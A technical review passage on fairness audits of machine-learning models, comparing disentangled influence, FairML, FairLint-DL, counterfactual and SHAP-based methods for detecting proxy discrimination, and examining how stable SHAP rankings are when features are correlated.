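The method uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress each record into a short list of numbers (the encoding) and then rebuild the record from it. To audit an attribute p, it works as follows:

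1. The encoder compresses a person's record. For the Adult data, the encoding has ten numbers.
2. A third network, the discriminator, tries to predict p from the encoding.
3. The decoder receives the encoding and the true value of p, and rebuilds the record.
4. Training rewards the encoder for accurate rebuilding and for making the discriminator fail. In the end, ideally, the encoding contains everything about the person except p.
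5. The auditor puts the decoder in front of the model under audit. The combination is a new model whose inputs are p and the encoding.
6. The auditor calculates the SHAP value of p in this new model, then repeats the whole procedure for the next attribute.

The encoder's training objective, which it tries to make as small as possible, is

L = MSE(x, x̂) − β × MSE(p, p̂)

x̂ is the rebuilt record, p̂ is the discriminator's guess, and MSE is the mean squared error. The constant β sets how much hiding p matters compared with rebuilding the record. It was 0.5 for the Adult data. When p has only two values, a different error measure replaces the second term.

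The worked model f = 2P + S, where P = 0.8Z + 0.6e, shows why this captures proxies. Suppose the encoding consists of e and S. The decoder rebuilds P from Z and e, so the new model is

1.6Z + 1.2e + S

The SHAP value of Z is now 1.6Z, which matches the effect measured in the removal tests and is twice the earlier conditional SHAP score. Interventional and conditional SHAP agree here because the new inputs are independent of each other. When the auditor changes Z, the decoder also changes P.

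However, other encodings are also perfect. The encoder could store Z × e instead of e, which is also independent of Z, and the decoder could still recover e by multiplying by Z again. The SHAP value of Z is then 1.6Z + 0.6e, so someone with Z = 1 and e = 1 gets 2.2 instead of 1.6, though the model and the person are the same. Individual scores, one of the method's main attractions, can therefore depend on which perfect encoding is used.

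Under either encoding, the average scores of the two groups differ by 3.2, which is the group gap. The same holds for any perfect encoding, because it makes p independent of the other inputs. An auditor who only wants the average effect could measure the group gap directly, without training three neural networks. Beyond the group gap, the audit finds effects that cancel out in the average and divides the total among individuals.

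### Checks on artificial data

Marx and colleagues first tested the audit on 5,000 rows in which x and y were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The data also contained the copies 2x, x², 2y and y², and a random number c with its own copies. The model added x and y and ignored everything else. Ordinary SHAP gave scores only to x and y. With a perfect encoding built by hand, the audit assigned the same influence to every column based on x or y and none to those based on c, which is correct for a test of indirect influence.

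With a trained encoding the pattern was similar but noisier, and c and its copies received some influence they should not have had. Marx and colleagues propose three error measures to detect such problems:

- Reconstruction error is the difference between the original record and the rebuilt one.
- Prediction error is the difference between the model's outputs for those two records.
- Disentanglement error is the discriminator's mean squared error divided by the variance of p. A value of 1 means that the discriminator does no better than guessing the average, and a value below 1 means that the encoding still reveals p.

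The false scores for c came with high prediction errors for some rows, a sign that the scores might be unreliable. A second experiment used small images of squares, ellipses and hearts. A neural network that recognised hearts with 97% accuracy should have depended on shape and not on position, size or rotation. The audit ranked shape first and gave the other features almost no influence, but its score for shape was also small. The prediction and disentanglement errors were high, again a warning sign.

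A disentanglement error of 1 is weak evidence if the discriminator is weak, because a stronger network might still predict sex from the encoding. As with the other removal tests, an auditor should test the encoding with a separate classifier before trusting a low score.

### Why the removal tests disagree about the Adult data

For the Adult data, Marx and colleagues audited a neural network without hidden layers, which is equivalent to a logistic regression. The model's inputs included sex. They dropped the numerical education column, turned each category into a yes-or-no column and pooled categories with fewer than 1,000 people. The model was right 84.9% of the time.

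Many features had similar influence in ordinary SHAP and in the disentangled audit, but the audit found substantially more influence for sex, and it found influence for nationality that ordinary SHAP had not shown. The result for sex is plausible because relationship and marital status were available as proxies. Marx and colleagues say it is unsurprising because sex has a large influence on income in the United States, but that fact about incomes can't confirm what this model does.

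Marx and colleagues then ran gradient feature auditing on the same model. Most of its scores clustered near zero, while the disentangled scores varied much more. They conclude that their method is much better at finding possible indirect influence. The comparison doesn't establish this, because nobody knew the true influence of each feature, and scores can vary more without being more accurate.

The two tests probably disagree partly because SHAP can record changes in predicted probability, while the other test measures changes in accuracy. If removing sex raises a woman's predicted chance of a high income from 10% to 20%, SHAP can record the change, but the model still predicts a low income for her, so its accuracy stays the same. Gains and losses in accuracy can also cancel out. This probably happened in Adler and colleagues' tree, where removing race changed 8% of predictions but left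 the accuracy at 83%, about what other models achieve on unaltered Adult data.

Altering columns separately is a less likely explanation here, although the new method was meant to fix that weakness. A model without hidden layers adds up a separate contribution from each column to get the log odds of a high income. If every column has the same average for men and women, the average log odds are also the same, whatever combinations of columns reveal about sex. Those combinations would matter more for a model that could use them.

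Errors in the encoding may also contribute. Reported errors were low for many features, but disentanglement errors were higher for some features with rare values. For those features, the encoding still contained information about the attribute, so the decoder could rebuild the proxies without p, and the score for p would be too low. Errors can also make scores too high, as happened with c. The global score averages absolute values, so random errors in individual scores don't cancel out, and a feature with no influence can appear to have some.

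Marx and colleagues could have checked both tests against a known answer, because their model was simple. The gap between men's and women's average log odds is the sum, over all columns, of the column's coefficient times the difference between men's and women's averages in that column. With a perfect encoding, the average disentangled scores for men and women should differ by that amount.

The published reviews of *Disentangling Influence* (2019) from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, raise related doubts. One reviewer feared that the autoencoder would fail to train properly on most real data, though the error measures would reveal the failure. Another found the comparisons with other methods unenlightening and asked for another dataset like Adult. A third questioned whether anyone can verify that an encoding has separated an attribute from the rest, but still recommended accepting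 the paper. The synthetic test does support the basic idea.

### FairML and SHAP on the same model

No sound study seems to have run both SHAP and FairML on the same census model. The closest is a blog post in *Inclusive Machine Learning* by Pretto, a practitioner who trained an XGBoost model (a large collection of decision trees) on the Adult data with race, sex and nationality among the inputs. FairML gave high scores to being white, from the United States and male, but the first two did not stand out in SHAP. Pretto's explanation is that their effects were hidden in other features until FairML removed the correlations.

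The result may instead come from how the software removes a column. All three columns are yes-or-no, and most people have a 1 in each. About 85% of people in the data are white, 90% are from the United States and 68% are male. If the software, like FairML's published formula, doesn't first subtract each column's average, removing "white" subtracts white people's average working hours from every white person's hours and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The model then receives absurd records for 85% of the people, and its output may change a lot even if it treats white and Black people identically.

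Replacing the column with its opposite, "not white", would be a simple check because it carries the same information. If the score drops sharply, the original score came largely from the coding. Pretto doesn't report such a check, so these results are not good evidence that FairML found proxies that SHAP had missed.

### The 96% figure from FairLint-DL

*FairLint-DL* appears to show a sharper conflict with SHAP. Its neural network had five hidden layers, trained on 22,792 of the Adult records and was 84.1% accurate. The network's inputs included age, race, sex and native country. The software changed all four of these protected attributes together in 500 test records and classified 96% of the cases as discriminatory, which the paper interprets as the model changing its prediction for nearly everyone. But SHAP ranked years of education first, at 0.891.

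The 96% figure doesn't support that interpretation. For each person, the software averages the predicted probability of a high income over all the altered versions and calculates the entropy of that average:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy (H) measures uncertainty. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and has a maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. The software classifies a case as discriminatory if H exceeds 0.1 bits, which happens whenever p is between about 1.3% and 98.7%. Suppose the model gives someone a 30% chance of a high income whatever their age, race, sex or country. Altering those attributes does not change the prediction, but the entropy is 0.88 bits, so the software classifies the case as discriminatory.

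The results on German credit records show the same flaw. The software classified all 200 cases as discriminatory, even though changing the attributes usually had little effect on the predicted probability. The model was only 68.5% accurate, and its predictions for most applicants were probably just uncertain.

The paper also reports a better measure, the lowest probability across a person's altered versions divided by the highest. On the Adult data this ratio averaged 0.581, and it was below 0.8 for 69.8% of people. The protected attributes therefore had a substantial direct effect on many predictions. But the ratio compares only the two extremes among up to 29,820 versions of each person (71 ages, five races, two sexes and 42 countries), some of which resemble nobody in the data. It can also be low when the absolute difference is small, as when a probability rises from 1% to 2%.

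Age may account for much of the effect. SHAP ranked it second, at 0.690, just ahead of marital status at 0.688 and far above race. The paper's discussion gives no score for sex. Because the software altered all four attributes at once, its main results cannot show whether race or sex had any effect. These results don't conflict much with SHAP's, since both indicate that a protected attribute plays a large role. They don't measure proxies, because the software left the other columns unchanged. The software also trained the network it audited, so an organisation's own model might behave differently.

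### Ethnicity and home ownership in Ireland

In *Within Binary Classification Algorithms*, Byrne, Caffrey and Le (2023) report a rare test outside the United States. They started with a 10% sample of Ireland's 2016 census and kept each household's main respondent if that person was aged 30 to 64 and had given complete answers, which left 113,617 people. They used a logistic regression and a random forest to predict whether each person owned or rented their home, which they treated as an indicator of wealth. The basic model with the most inputs used age, sex, ethnicity (Irish or not) and whether the person had a manual job.

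Byrne and colleagues used permutation importance, SHAP and a method that repeatedly drops the least useful feature. They report that the results agreed across both types of model and raised a concern about ethnicity. The short paper gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how important ethnicity was or how closely SHAP and permutation importance agreed.

Agreement between the two methods would not be surprising, because ethnicity was an input, there were few features, and both methods mainly measure direct use. To look for proxies, the researchers separately used sex, ethnicity, age and home ownership to predict whether someone had a manual job. If sex or ethnicity helps to predict the job, the job may be a proxy, but this test does not show whether the model uses it as one.

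### Models that never receive the protected attribute

Leaving sex out of the model is a stricter test of whether a method can find proxies, because any remaining influence of sex must be indirect. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict income with and without sex as an input. They used the Adult data and 2023 ACS data from California (203,278 people) and Louisiana (20,970 people).

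The table shows how much larger the share of predicted high earners was among men than among women. It also gives the difference between men's and women's average scores for the sex column while that column was still an input. These averages come from samples of people whom the model predicted to be high earners. One set of scores comes from SHAP and the other from LIME, which fits a simple model to the black-box model's outputs for data similar to each person's.

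| Data | Group gap with sex | Group gap without sex | SHAP difference for sex | LIME difference for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.014 | 0.132 |
| California | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.194 | 0.216 |

Deleting sex left 92% of the gap in the Adult data, but 59% in the ACS data for California and 50% in those for Louisiana, probably because the Adult data contain better substitutes for sex. Sex correlated strongly with marital status, relationship and occupation in the Adult data, but mainly with occupation in the ACS data, where husbands and wives share one relationship code. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021), which screened 45,222 Adult records for proxies but did not audit a model, also identified relationship as a risky feature.

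Across the three datasets, the SHAP difference for sex was larger where deleting the column reduced the gap more. LIME's scores did not follow this order, since its score was higher for the Adult data than for California. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. SHAP's score for sex indicates how much the model relies on that column, and so roughly how much deleting it would reduce the gap, but not how much of the gap would remain. On the Adult data, a reader who saw only the SHAP difference of 0.014 could not have known that the gap was more than ten times as large.

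After retraining the Adult model without sex, Papanikou and colleagues found that the SHAP contributions of marital status and relationship had risen. This was the most useful result from ordinary SHAP in any of these studies, because it identified the columns that had probably replaced sex. But an outside auditor usually can't obtain a second model trained without sex. A rise also doesn't prove that a column is a proxy for sex, since marital status may predict income for other reasons and gain importance whenever a correlated column is removed.

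Deleting race gave a different result. The gap between white and Black people barely changed in the Adult model, going from 0.099 to 0.102, but fell from 0.261 to 0.155 in Louisiana.

The SHAP scores came from small samples, with 100 people for each combination of group and outcome type in the Adult and California data, and 50 in the Louisiana data. The gaps were calculated from more people and are stronger evidence.

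### Counterfactual flips

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness Under Unawareness* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for models that do not receive the protected attribute. The audited model predicts income from data that excludes sex. A second classifier predicts sex from the same columns, and reached an AUC of 0.94 on the Adult data. A program then creates counterfactuals by altering the records of people predicted to have low incomes until the audited model predicts a high income.

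The auditor counts how often a counterfactual changes the classifier's prediction of the person's sex. If a woman's record has to look like a man's before the model predicts a high income, the model may be biased. Cornacchia and colleagues generated 100 counterfactuals for each person and tested ten models, seven ordinary and three designed to reduce bias. They used 40,699 records for training and 4,523 for testing.

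In the seven ordinary models, the classifier labeled 77% to 81% of women's counterfactuals as male, but only 7% to 10% of men's as female. The program that generated these counterfactuals could invent new records. When it had to choose from real people in the data, the figures were 84% to 86% for women and 7% to 9% for men.

The data alone could produce most of these differences. Men make up 68% of the records, and about 31% of men earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of women, so about 85% of high earners are men. If each woman were paired with a real high earner chosen at random, about 85% of those chosen would be men, which is almost exactly what the test found. The flips show that people who receive the model's favourable prediction mostly resemble men. This is evidence of an association with sex, but a model could produce it just by predicting these incomes accurately.

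The seven ordinary models look much fairer on another measure in the same study. Among people who really were high earners, the models' rates of correct predictions for men and women differed by only 2 to 8 percentage points. One of the models designed to reduce bias, trained with an adversary that predicts sex, had the smallest difference in flips, at 8 points instead of about 70. But on the second measure its difference was 14 points, more than any ordinary model's. Its difference in flips also rose to 54 points when the counterfactuals had to be real people. An auditor could therefore rank these models in opposite orders depending on the measure and the program.

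Cornacchia and colleagues also tried removing the proxies. They dropped sex, age, race, marital status and every column that correlated above 0.35 with any of them, which left education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. A classifier could still predict sex from these columns, with an AUC of about 0.80. In the seven ordinary models, between 37% and 95% of women's counterfactuals now looked male. The wide range suggests that models can differ greatly in how they use the same weak proxies. But it may also reflect the counterfactual program, because the figures changed considerably when the program chose real people as counterfactuals.

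To identify the proxies, the researchers measured how strongly each alteration correlated with the predicted probability of being male. For a neural network trained on the six columns, the correlation was 0.57 for longer working hours, 0.54 for more education and −0.52 for moving into clerical work. The method therefore identified specific columns as proxies in a model that never received sex as an input. Ordinary SHAP values for that model could not do this without separate data on people's sex. But hours and education are also among the most defensible reasons for predicting a high income, so identifying them as proxies does not settle whether using them is justified.

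## How far SHAP rankings can be trusted when features are correlated

Proxies often correlate with legitimate inputs as well as with the protected attribute. Postcode, for example, correlates with income. Many people read SHAP scores as a ranking, so it matters whether postcode would still rank above income if someone repeated the analysis. The order can change because retraining produces a different model, or because SHAP draws a different random sample to explain the same model, and an auditor should treat these two cases differently.

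### A simulation by Bank of England staff

The starkest figures come from *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog. (The views are their own.) They generated two artificial data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated ones. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each data set, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature.

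They then compared each ranking of the top ten features with the true order of the weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 500 runs, the correlation was close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the rank correlation was negative. In many runs, at least one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten.

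The median correlation between features was only about 0.20, which Cickovic and Serafino consider realistic for credit data. But some pairs were more strongly correlated, and the simulation doesn't separate their effect from that of the many weak correlations.

A more serious problem is that the "true" ranking describes what generated the outcome, which may not be what a fitted model uses. Suppose income affects default and postcode does not, but a random forest partly relies on postcode because it correlates with income. A high SHAP score for postcode would count as an error in this simulation, even though it would correctly show an auditor that the model relies on postcode.

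In the linear regression, correlation need not distort the scores. If features have the same spread, interventional SHAP and permutation importance both rank them by the size of the model's coefficients, however correlated the features are. Any disagreement with the true order must then come from the fitted coefficients. The simulation is therefore good evidence against using SHAP to find out what causes default, but only weak evidence against using it to find out what a model uses. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but their design does not support a claim that strong.

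Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods against known correct explanations and found that correlation between features affected the quality of the results more than the choice of method did.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features and reporting one score per group. That should give steadier scores, but if postcode and income are in the same group, an auditor looking for proxies can't tell from the group's score which of them the model relied on.

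### Why retrained models rank similar features differently

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when someone trains the same kind of model again. They prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a feature scores higher than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
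- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof assumes only that retraining a model can reverse the order in which two correlated features score. Suppose postcode scores higher than income in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say postcode above income. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, which is unfaithful to the model where income scores higher. Putting income above postcode causes the same problem with the other model. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

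A single ranking can't correctly describe two models that work differently, so the result is less surprising than its name suggests. It would be more useful to know how often retrained models differ in this way.

Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses postcode, income has less information left to add in later trees. In an idealised version, the favoured feature scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times as high when ρ is 0.9. In simulations at that correlation, the trees used the favoured feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on their depth. Random forests build each tree separately, so they divide the credit more evenly.

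Two correlated features are equally likely to rank in either order only if they are interchangeable in the data, with the same effect on the outcome and the same relationships to everything else. The training procedure must also favour neither, for instance by not breaking ties in column order. When both conditions hold, two retrained models disagree about the order half the time.

Caraker and colleagues measured how often XGBoost models reversed the order of two features as their effects on the outcome moved apart:

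| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

Two uncorrelated features with equal effects would also swap places at random, since only noise separates their scores. Correlation extends the problem to features whose effects clearly differ, but how far is uncertain. The table shows a 48% reversal rate when the effects differ by 0.2, while a finer test in the same paper, at a correlation of 0.90, found no reversals once the difference reached 0.2.

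The stability of SHAP rankings also depends on both conditions in real data. In the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which have 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the time.

### The claim that fairness audits are coin flips

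Caraker and colleagues apply the theorem to an audit that flags a proxy if it ranks above a correlated non-proxy feature. They conclude that if the two features are similarly important, an audit of a single model has about a 50% chance of flagging the proxy.

Their condition for "similarly important" is too loose to support this. Let Δ be the difference between the two features' average scores over many retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For a single model, the condition allows Δ to be as large as σ times a significance cut-off, which is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. But by a formula elsewhere in the paper, the probability that a model reverses the average order is

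Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when Δ is zero, but 31% when Δ is half of σ, 16% when they are equal, and 2.5% at the cut-off. The verdict is a coin flip only when the average scores are almost the same. The paper's further claim, that an audit of three protected attributes gets all three right only one time in eight, depends on the same assumption and also treats the three verdicts as independent.

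Ranking a proxy against another feature is also a poor way to detect discrimination, as the imaginary bank showed. We can extend the earlier worked example to see what a reversal means for the two groups. As before, Z is the protected attribute and P = 0.8Z + 0.6e is a proxy. Suppose that the outcome is P + K plus noise, where K is another input, and that retraining has produced two models:

A = 1.5P + 0.5K and B = 0.5P + 1.5K

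They are equally accurate, because each differs from P + K by half of P − K, in opposite directions. The table shows interventional SHAP importance and the group gap when K is the part of P unrelated to Z, and when K is a second proxy with its own noise, e₂.

| | K = e | K = 0.8Z + 0.6e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of P and K in model A | 1.28 and 0.40 | 1.28 and 0.43 |
| Importance of P and K in model B | 0.43 and 1.20 | 0.43 and 1.28 |
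| Group gap in model A | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Group gap in model B | 0.8 | 3.2 |

If K carries no information about Z, the gap in model A is three times the gap in model B. The reversal then reflects a real difference, and two auditors who reached different verdicts on the models could both be right. If K is a second proxy, the ranking still reverses but the gap stays the same, so an auditor who measured the gap would reach the same verdict on both models.

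The second case is more likely when the correlation between the two features is very high. P has a correlation of 0.8 with Z, so any feature whose correlation with P is 0.95 must have a correlation of at least 0.57 with Z, which makes it a proxy too. The reversals are therefore most common when which of the two features the model relies on has the least effect on the group gap.

### Different models or noise in SHAP

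Caraker and colleagues write that SHAP correctly describes each model and that their theorem is not a criticism of it. To test this on the breast cancer data, they counted a pair of features as unstable if its order reversed more than 10% of the time. Across 20 retrained neural networks, 87% of the 435 pairs were unstable. When they kept one network and ran Kernel SHAP 20 times, each with a different sample of 50 background rows, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows, 4% were.

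In a similar test of retrained models, 91% of pairs were unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP. Nearly all the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, so most of the instability in these data came from the models.

Some of the instability also came from changing the data. In the main XGBoost experiment, each retraining used a different split into training and test records, and 37% of pairs were unstable. When the records stayed the same and only the random seed changed, 23% were unstable. A fixed training set usually favours one of two similar features slightly, so the two are not necessarily equally likely to rank higher when only the seed changes.

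In larger data sets, SHAP's own sampling can cause more disagreement between rankings than retraining does. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the background sample separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement in two small data sets, of 392 and 988 people, but SHAP's sampling caused more in two data sets of about 45,000 people, one of them ACS income data from Virginia. The two studies differ in what they ranked as well as in the amount of data. Caraker and colleagues ranked features by global importance, which reduces noise by averaging over people, while Hwang and colleagues ranked them for one person at a time.

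Conditional SHAP does not prevent retraining from reversing a ranking. Caraker and colleagues prove that interchangeable features can still swap places, but their scores may barely change. Suppose that P and K are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, and that both equal 1 for some applicant. In model A, interventional SHAP gives P and K scores of 1.5 and 0.5, while conditional SHAP gives them 1.025 and 0.975. In model B, the scores are swapped. The ranking reverses under both methods, but each conditional score changes by only 0.05, which the ranks alone do not show.

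### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's global importance. They treat two features as tied if the difference between their averages is not statistically significant. This test is essential because the averages of two interchangeable features still differ slightly, and chance determines which is higher.

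The number of models required depends on how close the features are. To get the order of two features right 95% of the time, the auditor needs about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. For the two measures of tumour size, Δ is about 0.15σ, so M is about 120. In the experiment, averages of 25 models still reversed this pair 30% of the time. Averages of 50 never did, but there were only 50 models in total, so those averages probably all used the same models and could not disagree.

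Averaging scores across models describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but an applicant receives a decision from one model. In the example where K carries no information about Z, averaging models A and B gives importance scores of 0.85 for P and 0.80 for K. If the bank uses model A, these similar averages hide that its model relies mainly on the proxy and has the larger gap. Caraker and colleagues accept that someone investigating a deployed model needs that model's own scores, with a warning about instability. An outside auditor usually can't retrain a black-box model anyway.

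Retraining is more useful to a lender that has not yet chosen a model. *EvoXplain* (2025) proposes checking whether the explanations from many retrained models vary diffusely or in a structured way. If the explanations form distinct clusters, as those of models A and B do, the lender could compare the models' group gaps and choose the model with the smaller gap without losing accuracy.

### Random seeds and background data

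When the model stays fixed, any change in the scores comes from the SHAP calculation. In a linear model, for example, the software estimates μ, the feature's average in the formula β(x − μ), from the background rows. With 100 rows, the standard error is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. If β is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, everyone's score for the feature is typically off by about 0.2, in the same direction. With 1,600 rows, the typical error is 0.05.

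Hwang and colleagues explained each person's prediction five times with different samples of 100 background rows, the software's default limit. They then compared every pair of runs. The disagreement was greatest for a neural network called FT-Transformer:

| Data | People in the data | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
|---|---|---|
| ACS income, Virginia | 45,960 | 24% |
| German credit | 988 | 28% |
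| Diabetes | 392 | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit (loan defaults) | 45,000 | 49% |

On the loan default data, even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs, compared with 4% for German credit and 6% for diabetes. The scores changed much less than the ranks. The overall distance between two sets of scores almost never exceeded the benchmark Hwang and colleagues used for random variation. Small changes in scores can reorder a ranking when several features have similar scores, as correlated features often do.

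A single run can be misleading. The model gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run ranked the amount borrowed, the number of existing loans and the length of the loan highest, while another ranked savings, the current account and credit history highest. Over five runs, credit history ranked anywhere from 3rd to 11th. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

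More background data usually makes the rankings more stable. On the loan default data, using 1,600 background rows reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. Conditional SHAP was slightly more stable than interventional SHAP in a small test on the diabetes data, with the top feature changing in 5% to 6% of pairs rather than 7% to 9%.

Some users summarise the background data as a few typical records, which makes the ranking consistent between runs but can make it differ from the ranking based on the full data. For a decision tree trained on the loan default data, 89% of the explanations based on such summaries had different top-three features from those based on the full training data, compared with 6% for random samples of the same size. An auditor should therefore check that the ranking stays the same as the background sample grows, as well as from one run to the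 next.

### Small changes to a person's record

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, kept the background data fixed and varied each person's record. For each person in four fairness data sets, they used the program DiCE to generate similar, plausible records that receive a different prediction. They selected the records closest to the original and measured how much each feature's SHAP value changed. They tested a logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision tree, and report that small, realistic changes to a record can change its SHAP values considerably.

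Such a shift is not always a fault, because the efficiency property requires at least one score to change whenever the prediction does. For a logistic regression measured in log odds, as in this study, changing a feature by δ changes its interventional SHAP value by exactly βδ and does not affect the other features' values. A large shift then means only that the model is sensitive to that feature. A large shift in an unchanged feature's score is more worrying, because two nearly identical applicants could then receive different reasons for the same feature.

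Käsbohrer and colleagues also compare stability between groups of people. This matters for fairness in its own right because reasons that vary more for one group are less useful to its members, even if the model's decisions are equally accurate across groups.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, which was more stable than explanations derived from DiCE. Switching from SHAP to LIME or DiCE is therefore unlikely to make an audit more reliable.

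### How the data record age and race

SHAP scores also depend on how the data represent a protected attribute. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using XGBoost models and ACS data from Virginia. For one person, age ranked as the most important feature when given in years, but fifth when grouped into 12 ranges.

In a larger experiment, the income model was retrained with each way of grouping ages. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. For some people, its rank changed by as much as 20 places. Such a large change is possible with only eight features because each category of occupation, race and so on becomes a separate column. Age appeared less important when it was grouped into fewer ranges.

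Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one racial category could reduce the importance of race almost to zero. If the model is retrained on the merged categories, the lower score may be correct, because the race column no longer distinguishes the merged groups. But merging removes only some of the information in that column, and it leaves any proxies in place. Hwang, Bell and colleagues found that importance moved from race to other features. An auditor should therefore measure group gaps using the original racial categories, even if the model receives only the merged ones.

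An analyst could make these ordinary choices without intending to hide anything, but people can also manipulate explanations to make a protected attribute look unimportant. Hwang, Bell and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. For a proxy audit, that means asking for the records from before anyone grouped or merged their values.

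## SHAP methods built to explain gaps between groups

An auditor who knows people's race or sex can compare SHAP values between groups, input by input, to show which inputs produce a gap, even when the model never receives race or sex. Global importance ignores group membership because it averages absolute SHAP values over everyone. In the *FairLint-DL* audit, for example, race had a tiny SHAP score despite a large racial gap, and the global ranking did not show which inputs had produced the gap.

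### Splitting the gap by feature

Each person's SHAP values add up to that person's prediction minus the average prediction. The average prediction is the same for everyone, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's. If

Dᵢ = (average of φᵢ in group A) − (average of φᵢ in group B)

then

D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ = (average prediction in group A) − (average prediction in group B)

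Each Dᵢ is therefore feature i's share of the group gap. In the worked model f = 2P + S, P accounts for the whole gap of 3.2 and S for none. If P is unrelated to the protected attribute Z, its share is zero. If two proxies cancel, one has a share of 3.2 and the other −3.2. This split distinguishes the three cases much better than global importance did, and it takes very little extra work.

The shares always add up to the gap, but their sizes depend on the version of SHAP. If the auditor adds Z as an extra column and uses conditional SHAP, Z and P get 1.6 each. Interventional SHAP shows more clearly which inputs produce the gap. In a linear model, it gives each feature a share equal to its coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature.

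*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a page in SHAP's documentation, demonstrates the split on simulated loans to 10,000 people, about half of them women. Four hidden traits determine who defaults: income stability, income, spending restraint and consistency. The model, an XGBoost classifier, receives only noisy records of these traits. Sex affects none of the traits, so a gap between men and women must come from errors in the data or the model. The table shows the results of introducing different errors. The gap is the difference in the average log odds of default.

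| Error in the simulated data | Group gap | Features with a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Women's reported income is too low, by up to $30,000 | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| Women's records omit up to two late payments | Women look safer | Late payments |
| Women's recorded default rate is 30% instead of 40% | None | None |
| The same, and the model receives a "brand X purchase score" that correlates with sex | Women look safer | Purchase score |
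| The same, and women's job histories look too short | None measurable | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |
| The same, and the model receives sex | Women look safer | Sex and job history |

The wrong default rates affected the gap only when the model received an input that correlated with sex. When the job histories were also wrong, the two errors cancelled out on average, but women who didn't shop at brand X were still penalised for their job history.

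When the model also received sex, the purchase score's share moved entirely to the sex column, while job history's share stayed the same. The documentation concludes that the purchase score's share came from errors in the recorded outcomes and job history's from errors in the input. This comparison can separate the two kinds of error, but only if we know that men and women default at the same rate. With real data, a share for sex could also reflect a true difference that the other inputs don't capture. The simulated model was also unusually simple. Each tree made only one split, so no feature's effect depended on any other.

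The split can't show whether a feature's share is justified. The documentation acknowledges that if women really earned less, reported income would get the same kind of share as it did when their income was under-reported. The split also compares only averages, so it can't detect the imaginary bank's disguised rule or differences in spread between groups.

In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) apply a similar split to other measures, such as the rate of correct predictions among people who deserve a favourable decision. They also derive a significance test for each feature's share. On the Adult data, under most of the five attribution rules they tried, age and weekly hours penalised women, while marital status penalised men. They list all three as sources of gender unfairness, but if a model favours men overall, a feature that penalises men narrows the gap.

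Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also explain why an auditor should look at each group's average as well as the difference between them. Suppose income raises acceptance rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status instead raises men's acceptance rate and lowers women's, reducing its role raises the rate for women.

### Comparing only the protected attribute's scores

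*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* compares groups using only the SHAP values of the protected attribute. Besides the flawed test for equal outcomes, it proposes one for equality of opportunity, which requires that people whose actual outcome was good have the same chance of a favourable prediction, whatever their group. The auditor selects these people and checks whether the SHAP values for race have the same distribution in each racial group. A stricter test also repeats this check for people whose actual outcome was bad.

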